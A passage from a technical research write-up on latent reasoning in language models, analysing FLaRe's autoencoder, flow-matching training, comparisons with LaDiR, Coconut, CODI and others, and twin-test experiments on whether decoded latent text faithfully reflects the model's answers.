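Increasing the number of slots from 8 to 32 made reconstruction almost perfect but cut direct accuracy nearly in half. Across 66 autoencoders, which differed in size, training data and much else, the correlation between reconstruction and decoded accuracy was −0.12. This is so weak that neither better nor worse reconstruction is a good reason to pick an autoencoder.

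Ouali and colleagues attribute this to the amount of detail in the latent. The encoder takes the finished chain as input, but the flow model has to generate the whole latent from the question alone, including every detail the latent preserves.

This probably doesn't fully explain such a large drop, because the autoencoder with 32 slots recovers only 2.6 percentage points more of the chains than the one with 8.

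Half of the chains in GSM8K-Aug have 21 tokens or fewer, so a 32-slot latent usually has more slots than the text has tokens. The extra slots may be hard to generate even when they contain almost no information, and the flow-matching loss counts errors in all slots equally.

Research on images points the same way. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the trade-off is mostly a matter of geometry. The diffusion loss treats every direction in the latent space as equally important, but the decoder is much more sensitive to some than to others. Two changes to the geometry, with the encoded information held fixed, improved the generated images, lowering their FID from 1.25 to 1.07. (FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones.)

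Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, compared 13 image autoencoders and found that more exact reconstruction went with *worse* generation, with a correlation of about 0.8. They also averaged each latent with its nearest neighbour, decoded the midpoint and checked whether the results looked like real images. This test predicted good generation much better, with a correlation of about 0.85. PLANNER's PPL_int is a similar test for text, but it averages two random latents.

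Their explanation is that a diffusion model tends to produce latents between the ones it trained on, and training for reconstruction leaves that space empty.

### Leaving room for near misses

FLaRe therefore corrupts the autoencoder's training data in three ways. Random tokens replace 30% of the encoder's input, as in LaDiR and PLANNER. Half of the latents are mixed with noise:

z ← 0.7 · z + 0.71 · ξ

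where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. For a number with a variance of 1, about half of the result is then noise. The third corruption is dropout on the latent, with a probability of 0.4, which Ouali and colleagues took from Cosmos.

| Corruption in training | Reconstruction | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| All except dropout | 96.1% | 44.8% | 51.0% |
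| All except noise | 94.2% | 44.5% | 50.8% |
| All except random tokens | 99.6% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| None | 99.8% | 43.8% | 49.4% |

Using all three together works better than any other combination in the table, although it makes reconstruction less exact. Ouali and colleagues found that without corruption, a latent close to the right one may keep the plan of the solution but decode to different numbers. Corruption makes each chain occupy a region of latent space, so the flow model only has to produce a latent somewhere in that region.

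The gains over using no corruption are modest, at 3 to 4 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so one point is about 13 questions, and the smaller differences in these tables could be chance. In LaDiR, removing just one kind of corruption lowered the score by 14 points or more.

### Equations instead of sentences

The encoder's input made a bigger difference. In one of the paper's examples, Lucy's orange trees produce 4 oranges each, an orange sells for $2, and she wants to earn $80. The solution takes several sentences in ordinary language, but in symbolic form it is just 4*2=8, then 80/8=10, then the answer, 10.

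Eight slots can store nearly all the symbolic reasoning chains in the data exactly, but fewer than half of the chains written in ordinary language. Most of what the ordinary-language chains add, such as the trees, the dollars and the wording, is already in the question.

FLaRe's encoder therefore reads the symbolic chain, and its decoder learns two routes back to text. The *symbolic route* writes the equations from the latent alone. The *language route* writes full sentences, but it also receives the question, because the latent doesn't contain the names and units. The autoencoder's loss has one reconstruction term for each:

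loss = E[−log p(symbolic chain | z) − log p(sentences | z, question)] + β · KL

| Encoder reads | Decoder writes | Reconstruction | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Sentences | 43.8% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| Equations | Sentences, with the question | – | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Equations | Equations | 98.5% | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| Equations | Both | 99.1% | 50.7% | 61.3% |

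In the second row, the decoder has only the language route, so it must have had the question when it produced the text that scored 59.8%. A 3-billion-parameter model given the question can solve part of the problem itself, so the decoded scores may partly reflect the decoder's own problem-solving.

The 61.3% in the last row may have the same explanation. Ouali and colleagues' comparison of training data for the autoencoder includes a model with the same reconstruction and direct accuracy but a decoded accuracy of only 56.9%. If that figure comes from the symbolic route, adding the language route improved decoded accuracy by about one point instead of six. Direct accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, rose by two points.

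The sentences are easier to follow than the symbolic text, but they are weaker evidence of what the latent contains. A number in either could come from the latent or from a guess by the decoder, and a number in the sentences could also come directly from the question.

### A decoder that changes the latents

The decoder also affects direct accuracy, even though the answer reader never uses it:

| Decoder | Reconstruction | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
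|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, fine-tuned | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 3B, frozen | 96.5% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| 1B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| 1B, frozen | 95.3% | 37.2% | 43.4% |

Ouali and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A stronger decoder may cope better with imperfect latents, but that would explain only the decoded scores. Alternatively, the encoder may leave out details that a strong decoder can fill in, which gives the flow model less to generate. That would explain both columns, and it would also mean that some of what the decoder writes was never in the latent.

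### Training near pure noise

LaDiR samples the training time t uniformly between pure noise and the clean latent. Uniform sampling gave the worst results of all the distributions Ouali and colleagues tried. At low noise, most of the latent is intact and the model only has to remove the remaining noise. Uniform sampling provides too little training at high noise, where the task is harder because the model has to find a solution almost entirely from the question.

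FLaRe therefore concentrates training near pure noise:

t = sigmoid(s), where s is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.8

With this shift, half of the training examples have t above 0.88, and fewer than 1% have t below 0.5. Larger latents need an even stronger shift, because the same amount of noise hides less of their content. If the 32-slot model trained with the same distribution of t as the 8-slot model, that could explain part of its poor score.

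Averaging the model's weights over the course of training also helped a lot. In one experiment, the averaged weights ended up 7 to 10 points more accurate than the latest ones.

### Teaching the answer reader to expect mistakes

In LaDiR's first stage, the answer reader trains only on the encoder's clean latents, which differ from what it reads in real use. To see how much this mismatch matters, Ouali and colleagues changed only what the reader trains on.

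With clean latents, direct accuracy was 45.7%. Adding a little random noise to them barely helped (46.1%), evidently because random noise doesn't closely resemble the errors a flow model makes. Using the flow model's own one-step estimates of the clean latent raised direct accuracy to 51.7%, and an equal mix of those estimates and noisy latents raised it to 53.3%. Decoded accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% throughout, so the latents were about equally good in every case, and almost all of the gain came from reading them better.

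At this stage, the answer loss shouldn't change the flow model through the one-step estimates. When Ouali and colleagues allowed this, direct accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.2%. They think the estimates are too rough, which makes the answer loss conflict with the flow-matching loss.

### Several solutions to each question

GSM8K-Aug has roughly one solution per question, so the flow model could learn to turn every noise draw into the same latent for a given question. To prevent this, Ouali and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, write 16 more solutions to each question. After they removed incorrect and duplicate solutions, 216,000 remained.

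These raised direct accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0% and decoded accuracy from 56.7% to 59.7%. New questions in the same style didn't help direct accuracy (51.7%), and harder questions in the style of the MATH benchmark lowered it to 46.3%. This drop suggests that the recipe may not generalise well, though a model with 1 billion parameters may just have had too much to learn.

### Learning from its own solutions

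FLaRe's second stage uses 100,000 new questions that come with answers but no solutions. For each group of 1,024 questions, it works as follows:

1. The flow model generates eight latents per question from different noise draws.
2. The decoder turns each latent into equations, without the question.
3. A program keeps the distinct chains whose final answer is correct. At the start, about 65% of questions have at least one.
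4. The encoder turns these chains back into latents, which become new targets for the flow model.
5. The flow model generates another latent from fresh noise in 10 denoising steps, and the answer reader answers from it. The answer loss passes back through all 10 steps.

The combined loss is

loss = 5 · (0.75 · L_new + 0.25 · L_old) + L_answer

where L_new is the flow-matching loss on the new targets and L_old is the same loss on examples from the first stage. The check in step 3 covers only the final answer, so a chain with faulty steps can pass if it ends on the right number.

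| Second stage | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before it | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| Full version | 59.1% | 62.6% |
| No answer loss | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Answer loss trains only the reader, not the latents | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Answer loss through 1 denoising step | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Answer loss through 5 denoising steps | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| No check of the final answer | 57.1% | 60.7% |
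| No new targets | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| Generated latents as targets, not re-encoded ones | 58.4% | 62.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement depends on the answer loss, and most of it depends on letting that loss change how the latents form. In LaDiR, this step could make latents more useful to the answer reader while their decoded text gets worse. Here the decoded answers improved slightly, from 60.0% correct when the loss trained only the reader to 62.6% when it also changed the latents. But this stage lasts only 1,600 updates, and a correct final number doesn't guarantee that the steps before it make sense.

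The last row tests whether the generated latents contain useful reasoning beyond their text. Decoding a latent and encoding the text again removes anything the text doesn't express, so if the generated latents contained such reasoning, they should have made better targets than the re-encoded ones. They did very slightly worse. This is weak evidence, though, because removing the new targets altogether also made almost no difference to direct accuracy.

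### How FLaRe compares with other methods

Most other forms of latent reasoning have no autoencoder. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, in which the model feeds its last internal state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. Training gradually replaces written steps with these states. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same feedback, but the model also learns to write out its reasoning. Training then matches the model's internal states just before the answer with and without written reasoning.

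*Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration* (PCCoT; Wu, Teng and Tu, 2025) updates all the latent reasoning vectors together over a few rounds. *KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) does this too, and also trains the vectors to reproduce a compressed copy of the attention keys and values that the model would store for a written chain of thought.

Ouali and colleagues give these direct accuracies on GSM8K for three sizes of model:

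| Method | 0.5B | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 59.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
| No reasoning | 27.3% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Coconut | 28.2% | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| LaDiR, reimplemented | 39.3% | 40.6% | 41.5% |
| PCCoT | 30.6% | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| CODI | 39.1% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| KaVa | 46.9% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| FLaRe | 53.8% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

FLaRe leads the latent methods at the two smaller sizes and is level with KaVa at the largest. It still trails written reasoning, by 3.4 points at 1B and 7.2 at 3B. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, CODI does better than FLaRe at 1B (61.1% to 58.8%). Nearly half of SVAMP's questions contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, and such numbers are rare in FLaRe's training data.

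FLaRe also trained on more data than the other methods. Of those, only LaDiR used the extra solutions, and none used the 100,000 new questions. When trained on GSM8K-Aug alone, without the second stage, FLaRe's flow model scored 51.9%, below PCCoT, CODI and KaVa. It may be fair to count the extra data as part of FLaRe's method, since a language model has no earlier training in flow matching, but the table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms.

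The baselines are also uncertain. Coconut's 36.1% comes from weights that other researchers released, while Kuzina and colleagues list it at 45.3%. And a good score doesn't prove that the latent vectors produced it. Wu and colleagues trained a model the same way as PCCoT but without latent vectors, and it scored 52.4%, only a point lower than PCCoT.

LaDiR's result is the hardest to interpret. Kang and colleagues reported more than 84% on GSM8K, but with an 8-billion-parameter model and different training data. The 40.6% comes from a version that LaDiR's competitors built. That version trained on the same questions and solutions as FLaRe's first stage, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But it starts from noise at twice the normal scale and picks the words of its answer partly at random, while FLaRe uses normal noise and always takes the most probable word. The larger noise scale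 is meant to produce more varied solutions, which helps little with a single attempt. LaDiR's score also hardly changes between 0.5B and 3B parameters, while every other method improves considerably, so something other than model size probably limited it.

### A quarter of the time, on short problems

With two denoising steps, FLaRe answered a question in 68 milliseconds on one graphics card, compared with 267 milliseconds for a written chain of thought. Its accuracy was 57.4%, which Ouali and colleagues describe as 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning. That percentage compares FLaRe with a publicly released model that scored 59.3%. Their own written-reasoning model scored 62.5%, and FLaRe's accuracy was 92% of that. FLaRe got its best score with 20 steps, which took 461 milliseconds, longer than writing the reasoning out.

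The written chains in this test were also very short, at about 28 tokens including the answer. A latent model could save more time on longer reasoning, but it would also need more room in the latent, and adding slots hurt FLaRe most. Ouali and colleagues built a version that uses 8, 12 or 16 slots depending on the chain's length. It did no better than 8 slots on GSM8K-Aug, where hardly any chain needs more, so its value for longer problems is untested.

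The symbolic format is another constraint because it suits arithmetic, where a few equations capture nearly everything that matters. For other mathematics, Ouali and colleagues used a language model to translate written solutions into a broader symbolic language, and about 90% of the translations passed a second check. KaVa depends less on the format than FLaRe does. KaVa scored 55.7% after training on ordinary sentences, almost the same as with equations, whereas FLaRe's accuracy fell by about 10 points when its encoder was given sentences.

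## What does the decoder show partway through denoising?

The decoder can turn any latent of the right size into text, including one that is still mostly noise. Decoding at several points between pure noise and the finished latent produces a series of texts. How to interpret the series depends on which vectors the decoder received, even though it may look like a model correcting its own work.

### The noisy latent and the model's guess

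Partway through denoising, we can decode either the noisy latent, z_t, or the model's current estimate of the clean latent, z_t − t · u, which can be far from z_t.

Training on squared error pushes the guess towards an average of the clean latents that are still possible. To see how much weight each one gets, suppose that a latent is a single number and that only +1 and −1 occur, equally often. If +1 has probability p, given what the model has to go on, then a guess g has an expected squared error of

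p · (g − 1)² + (1 − p) · (g + 1)²

The expected squared error is smallest at g = 2p − 1. A model that gives +1 a probability of 75% therefore does best with a guess of 0.5, although no text has a latent of 0.5.

The noisy latent determines p. With the straight-line mixture that LaDiR and FLaRe use, Bayes' rule gives odds of exp(2(1 − t) · z_t / t²) in favour of +1, and the best guess is

g = tanh( (1 − t) · z_t / t² )

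At t = 0.8, a noisy latent of 0.3 gives a guess of 0.09, almost midway between the two possibilities, because +1 is only about 55% likely. At t = 0.3, a noisy latent of 0.5 gives a guess of 0.999, which is almost +1 even though the noisy latent is only halfway there.

A real latent has thousands of numbers, and the evidence from them adds up. Suppose a latent has 100 numbers that are either all +1 or all −1. A typical noisy version at t = 0.8 would already bring the guess to within 0.001 of the right value. The more numbers two candidate texts differ by in their latents, the earlier the texts separate during denoising. This may be why PLANNER settles the topic of a summary long before the details. By the same reasoning, a single digit could be one of the last things to settle.

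### Decoding a blend

A decoder trained on clean or lightly corrupted latents was not trained on such averages, but it will still output text. That text might match one of the candidates, be generic, or combine parts of several candidates.

Zhang and colleagues tested PLANNER's decoder on blends of the latents of two long hotel reviews. One reviewer praises a hotel's location in downtown Vancouver, and the other begins by saying they "did not use timeshare points". Given 60% of the first latent and 40% of the second, the decoder wrote "i did not stay in a very good part of vancouver", the opposite of the first reviewer's opinion. With the proportions reversed, it wrote that the guest had paid a rate of $59, a price that appears in neither review. Both claims read naturally, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a blend.

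The texts PLANNER decodes early in denoising tend to be generic. A hotel review decoded at t = 0.7 consists largely of phrases such as "Great staff" and "Great pool", which would fit thousands of reviews. An average of many possible reviews might produce roughly this kind of text.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the decoded guesses match the original texts. They added different amounts of noise to the latents of real texts, had PLANNER guess the clean latents, and decoded the guesses. Averaged over noise levels from zero to pure noise, PLANNER's BLEU score was 38.6 for hotel reviews and 57.9 for one-sentence news summaries. Diffusion-LM, which adds noise to word vectors, scored 26.2 on the hotel reviews. PLANNER's advantage was greatest at high noise levels.

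### LaDiR's decoded solutions

Kang and colleagues printed decoded text from different denoising times for two problems. The first is a Countdown puzzle, where LaDiR has to reach 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25:

| Time t | First equation | Second equation | Third equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningless text | | |
| 0.8 | 43 + 8 = 51 | 54 − 24 = 30 | 51 + 30 = 81 |
| 0.7 | 43 + 10 = 53 | 54 − 25 = 28 | 53 + 28 = 81 |
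| 0.6 | 43 + 9 = 52 | 54 − 27 = 27 | 52 + 27 = 79 |
| 0.5 | 43 + 9 = 52 | 54 − 25 = 29 | 52 + 28 = 80 |
| 0.4 | 43 + 9 = 52 | 54 − 25 = 29 | 52 + 30 = 82 |
| 0.25 and 0 | 43 + 9 = 52 | 54 − 25 = 29 | 52 + 29 = 81 |

The second problem is about the ages of three iPhones. Suzy's is one year old, Ben's is "two times older" than hers, and Brandon's is four times as old as Ben's. LaDiR uses two blocks and correctly answers 8:

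| Time t | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningless text | Meaningless text |
| 0.9 | Bob is 2 years older than Alice, who is 1, so he is 2 = 1 + 1 | Something's "Instagram" is four times as old as Ben's, so Ben's is 1 * 4 = 4 |
| 0.8 | Ben's age is 2 * 1 = 2 | Brandon's phone is 2 * 4 = 8 years old, followed by stray web code |
| 0.7 and below | Ben's iPhone is 2 * 1 = 2 years old | Brandon's iPhone is 2 * 4 = 8 years old |

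The paper doesn't say whether these texts come from noisy latents or from guesses at the clean latent. The meaningless text at t = 1 suggests noisy latents, which are pure noise at that point. A guess at t = 1 would be an average over possible solutions, and PLANNER's results suggest that it would at least be on topic. PLANNER's news summary already mentioned police and a car at t = 0.95, when the clean latent accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the noisy one, so PLANNER almost certainly decoded guesses.

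But the readable sentences at t = 0.9 suggest that LaDiR's texts come from guesses too. At that point, a noisy latent contains nine parts noise to one part clean latent, or eighteen parts if the starting noise is doubled, as in LaDiR's main experiments. The decoder was trained with only three parts noise. If the diffusion model uses the same scale as the decoder, a noisy latent at t = 0.9 should be very hard to decode. Perhaps the first row shows the decoded starting noise and the other rows show guesses.

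A wrong number in a decoded guess reflects the model's own uncertainty, but one in a decoded noisy latent may come from leftover noise, and the model's guess at that moment could already be right.

### Correcting a mistake or coming into focus?

Kang and colleagues see these examples as self-correction, in which LaDiR goes back and fixes its earlier steps, much as a reasoning model does in writing. A simpler explanation is that the latent may have contained only an unclear version of the right solution, rather than a definite wrong one, and the decoder had to turn it into definite numbers.

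The Countdown table fits the simpler explanation well. LaDiR's plan for reaching 81 is the same from the first readable text to the last: add the 9 to 43, subtract the 25 from 54 and add the two results. Only the numbers change, and they fall just above and below the correct ones. The 9 first appears as 8 and then as 10, and the 25 appears as 24 and 27.

Kang and colleagues describe the early mistakes as arithmetic errors, but 14 of the 15 equations in the wrong solutions are true. At t = 0.8, for example, all three equations are true and the total is 81. The solution fails only because it uses 8 and 24, which aren't among the given numbers. The decoder is a language model that writes from left to right, so once it has written "43 + 8 =", it can calculate the 51 itself. A slightly unclear latent and a decoder that can add would produce text like this.

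Ouali and colleagues found near misses in autoencoders trained without corruption, where the plan was right but the numbers were different. Those near misses came from small errors in a latent too. The wrong numbers in the Countdown table therefore don't necessarily come from faulty reasoning.

The iPhone problem is less clear-cut, because the relationship changes as well as the numbers. In the first block, "2 years older" becomes "two times older". The decoder doesn't see the question, so it may have supplied a common phrase where the latent was vague. It probably supplied Alice and Bob too, since they are common names in word problems. In the second block, 1 * 4 = 4 becomes 2 * 4 = 8. This requires only Ben's age to change, because the decoder can do the multiplication. LaDiR had also finished the first block, which gives Ben's age as 2, before it started the second.

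The Countdown example suggests that some calculation takes place during denoising. Its three equations settle in order, at t = 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, and the third depends on the results of the other two. At t = 0.5, the decoder correctly wrote 54 − 25 = 29 but then used 28 in the next equation. A language model that was only continuing its own text would probably have copied the 29, so the 28 seems to come from the latent. The model may not have computed that part of the solution yet, or it may have computed it but encoded it imprecisely.

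Two chosen examples that both end correctly aren't enough to tell whether the model corrects itself. LaDiR got about a quarter of the four-number Countdown puzzles wrong on its first try, and the decoded texts for those puzzles may well have become clearer in the same way while ending in a wrong solution. PLANNER's summary gained the false detail "forensic DNA" in the last steps, as the text became more specific. Better evidence of self-correction would be a clear but wrong plan that is replaced by a different, correct one, in a series of decoded texts not chosen for its ending.

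### More steps improve the text much more than the answer

Ouali and colleagues tested whole runs instead of individual examples. They varied the number of denoising steps in FLaRe and scored both the answer reader's answers (direct accuracy) and the answers in the decoded text (decoded accuracy). After the second stage of training, the results on GSM8K were as follows:

| Denoising steps | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
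|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| 20 | 59.1% | 62.6% |

Before the second stage, the contrast was even sharper. Direct accuracy was 55.3% with either one or twenty steps, while decoded accuracy rose from 40.6% with one step to 58.2% with two and 61.3% with twenty. Going to forty steps lowered neither model's accuracy by more than a point.

Each row is a separate run from pure noise to t = 0, so the five-step result doesn't show the twenty-step run partway through. The one-step result is the same as the model's first guess in the twenty-step run, because a single step from pure noise goes all the way to that guess.

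After one denoising step, the answer reader was correct and the decoded text was wrong on at least 265 of the 1,319 test questions, more than a third of those the reader got right. Judging the model by its decoded text at that point would badly underestimate it.

Between one denoising step and twenty, the decoded text became correct on about 340 more questions, while the reader's answer became correct on only about 30 more. Unless many answers changed in both directions, the reader mostly gave the same answer before and after the text improved. Ouali and colleagues point out that the decoder doesn't receive the question, so its gains must come from better latents. That inference is sound, but the better latents made little difference to the reader's answers. For FLaRe on these problems, a decoded solution that goes from wrong to right is therefore poor evidence that the model's answer has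 changed.

### Why the answer can be right when the text is wrong

Part of the explanation is that FLaRe's answer reader was trained on the model's own one-step guesses, while the decoder was trained only on the encoder's latents with random corruption added.

Some of the wrong text after one step may be a side effect of guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the question and may make the first guess especially hard to decode. At pure noise, the noisy latent contains no information about the clean one, so the ideal guess is the average latent of all the solutions that fit the question. In the example with +1 and −1, suppose the question makes +1 60% likely. The average is then 0.2, compared with 0 without the question. FLaRe's guidance strength of 4 turns this into 4 · 0.2 − 3 · 0 = 0.8, which is close to a real latent. But if the question makes +1 certain, the guided guess is 4 · 1 −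 3 · 0 = 4, far beyond any real latent. FLaRe's latents are scaled to average about zero, so its guided guesses could overshoot in the same way.

The answer reader also receives the question, and it still gets 39.3% of the answers right without the latent. In principle, that is enough to cover all 265 questions. After one step the reader scores 17 points higher, so the question alone can't account for its whole score, but the extra correct answers might come from the latents that decode correctly.

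Whether latents help the reader even when their decoded text is wrong depends on how much two groups of questions overlap: those that decode correctly after one step and those the reader can answer without the latent. If more than 19% of the questions are in both groups, the groups together cover less than 56.7% of the questions, so the reader must have got some answers right with the help of latents whose decoded text was wrong. The overlap would be about 14% if the groups were unrelated, and it is probably higher because easy questions are likely to be in both. But the 39.3% answered without the latent may underestimate what the reader can do with the question alone, since a missing latent is unfamiliar input.

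The answer reader may also combine information from the question and the latent. If a latent clearly represents an addition but blurs a 9 into an 8, the decoder cannot correct the error and writes the wrong sum. The answer reader can take the operation from the latent and the 9 from the question.

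## Does the answer follow the reasoning that the decoder shows?

When FLaRe's decoder writes a correct chain without access to the question, most of that chain must have been in the latent. But the answer reader also receives the question, and it may be able to solve an easy problem from the question alone. The decoded text and the answer would then agree only because both are correct.

We need an intervention that changes the latent and leaves the question as it is, because the texts and answers would keep agreeing however many we compared. If the answer changes to match the new latent, it depends on the latent. If it stays the same, the model could have given it without the reasoning in the text.

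### The twin test

Ouali and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, the twin test, on FLaRe and three other latent reasoners. They paired each GSM8K question with a twin that had one number changed. In their example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The solution is 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the solution is 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19.

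The researchers first run the model on the twin and save the latent it generates. They then give the model the original question, where Ann is 9, but replace its own latent with the twin's. The question leads to 21 and the twin's latent leads to 19. An answer of 19 means the model followed the latent, 21 means it followed the question, and any other number counts as neither.

Many questions can't be edited this cleanly. The changed number had to appear only once in the question and be used in only one step. After the change, every step still had to give a whole number, and neither the new number nor the new answer could appear in the original solution. These conditions left 824 pairs.

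| System | Follows the latent | Keeps to the question | Neither | Follows, on pairs solved without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 97.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 29.5% | 63.2% | 19.2% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 20.8% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 19.8% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 8.7% | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 15.0% | 47.7% | 76.1% |

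The 97.2% and 39.7% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models received different kinds of solution. The model that reasons in writing received the twin's correct solution, which the researchers had worked out from the reference. The latent models received whatever they had generated for the twin themselves, which was often wrong. When FLaRe's answer matched neither number, it had nearly always got the twin wrong without any injection too (98% of the time after the first stage of training and 96% after the second).

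The last column is fairer because it counts only the pairs where the model answers both questions correctly without intervention. On those pairs, FLaRe usually follows the latent, CODI and PCCoT do so about two-thirds of the time, and Coconut rarely does. But judging from the follow rates, these pairs make up at most 43% of the total for FLaRe's first stage and 49% for its second, and they are probably the easier ones.

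Ouali and colleagues assume that the injected latent is correct on these pairs because the model answered the twin correctly. But the answer reader may have solved the twin from the question despite a faulty latent. If so, the reader isn't the cause when the same latent later fails to produce the twin's answer.

### Why the answer follows less after the second stage

FLaRe's second stage, which trains the model on its own checked solutions, raised accuracy. Yet on the pairs solved without injection, the share of answers that followed the latent fell from 91.4% to 76.1%. Ouali and colleagues also replaced the latent in a cruder way and measured accuracy on the original GSM8K questions:

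| Latent given to the answer reader | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| The mean latent | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| None | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Another question's | 5.9% | 21.6% |

Removing the latent lowers the second-stage model's score by 19.8 points and the first-stage model's by 14.7, so the second-stage model benefits more from its own latents. But substituting a latent from another question hurts the second-stage model much less than the first-stage model. After the first stage, the answer reader's output almost always follows the wrong latent, while after the second stage it sometimes does not.

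Ouali and colleagues say only that the model relies a little more on the question after this stage. The training may explain why. In the first stage, the answer reader trains partly on slightly noisy versions of correct latents, so relying on the latent usually leads to the correct answer. In the second, it trains only on generated latents, and the loss is still computed against the correct answer when the latent leads to a wrong one. The reader can therefore lower its loss by relying more on the question whenever the latent seems unreliable.

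This helps accuracy but can mislead anyone who relies on the decoder, because the decoded text may contain a mistake that the reader has corrected without showing it.

The fall may also look worse than it is. The twin test makes the question and the latent conflict, which wouldn't normally happen, and a reader that follows the question when they conflict may still depend on the latent when they agree. If it took the plan from the latent and the 9 from the question, it would answer 21, just as if it had ignored the latent. The 91.4% and the 76.1% also come from different sets of questions, because each model has its own set of pairs solved without injection.

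### Does the text show what the answer follows?

The twin test so far involves only the latents, not the decoder. Ouali and colleagues also tested the decoded text with a values-in-order test, which checks whether every intermediate result of the reference solution and the final answer appear in the text in the right order. FLaRe passed on 46.0% of questions after the first stage and 48.6% after the second.

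The other systems have no decoder, so the researchers applied the model's own output layer to each latent vector and took the most probable token. CODI passed on 38.5% of questions, Coconut on 19.1% and PCCoT on 7.8%. A model with six empty pause positions and no latent reasoning passed on 3.8%, and random values almost never passed.

The comparison with FLaRe is rough. The test is stricter for FLaRe because its decoder has to write each number in full, while for the others the first token is enough. But the decoder may also compute a missing result itself, which an output layer can't do, and that would favor FLaRe.

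After the second stage, 62.6% of the decoded texts end with the right answer, so for at least 14% of all questions the text reaches the right answer without showing all the reference steps in order. Some of these texts must use a different valid solution, which the test counts as a failure. Others may contain a faulty step and still end with the right number.

The most direct test of the decoded text combines reading with following. It uses the twin pairs where the edit changes an intermediate result, as when the brother's present age goes from 18 to 16. The researchers checked whether the text decoded from the injected latent showed the twin's values and whether the model gave the twin's answer:

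| System | Text shows the twin's values | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

How well the decoded text and the answer agree depends on which of the two we start from. When FLaRe's answer follows the twin, the text shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI and PCCoT. So when the latent changes the answer, FLaRe's decoded text seldom fails to show the change.

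Someone monitoring the model starts with the decoded text and hopes that it explains the answer. When the text shows the twin's values, the answer follows them only about half the time, compared with 12% to 19% of the time when the text doesn't show them. The text is therefore informative, but much less reliable than written reasoning in the same experiment.

Ouali and colleagues attribute most of the gap to errors later in the latent. Suppose the text for Ann's twin reads 8 × 2 = 16 and then 16 × 3 = 48. It gives the twin's value, 16, but reaches the wrong conclusion. If the answer reader also outputs 48, it has followed the text, but the test counts this as a failure to follow. If it outputs 50, the text doesn't explain the answer.

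We can't separate these two cases using the published figures, because they measure whether the answer matches the twin's correct answer, not whether it matches the last number in the decoded text. The 41% therefore probably underestimates how often the answer agrees with the text, though we can't tell by how much.

### Following the latent without following the steps

Even with better scoring, the twin test couldn't show whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The chains that FLaRe's encoder compresses end with the final answer, so a latent for Ann's twin can hold both the 16 and the 19. The answer reader might copy the 19 without using the 16, and the test can't detect this because the injected latent changes both numbers at once. The 97.2% for written reasoning has the same problem, since the injected steps also end with the answer.

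So the twin test is good evidence that FLaRe's answers depend on its latents. The decoded text would be faithful if the answers depended on the reasoning in those latents, but the test is weaker evidence of that. To show it, changing only the 16 would have to change the answer.

The steps might still have mattered earlier, when the model generated the latent. Perhaps it needed to compute 16 to get 19. But the model generates all eight slots together, so the order of the equations in the text doesn't show the order in which it computed them.

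We also can't assume that LaDiR would behave like FLaRe, because Ouali and colleagues did not run the twin test on LaDiR. The nearest evidence is the block-swapping test on Uni-LaDiR, but that test involved no decoded text to compare with the answer.

### The dispute over Coconut and CODI

Researchers have argued for longer about the same question in Coconut and CODI, which feed their internal states back as inputs and have no autoencoder. Some find what looks like reasoning in the vectors, and others ask whether the model uses it.

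In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) provide the best evidence that the reasoning is present in the latent vectors. They listed the ten most probable tokens for each vector and searched the lists for a complete reference solution. Across four models, they found one for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the model got right, but only 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. The best of five solutions taken from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists aren't long enough to contain just any solution.

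The search could also use numbers from the question. Without them, the success rate for three of the four models dropped to between 8% and 17%, which suggests that their latents mostly hold intermediate results rather than numbers from the question.

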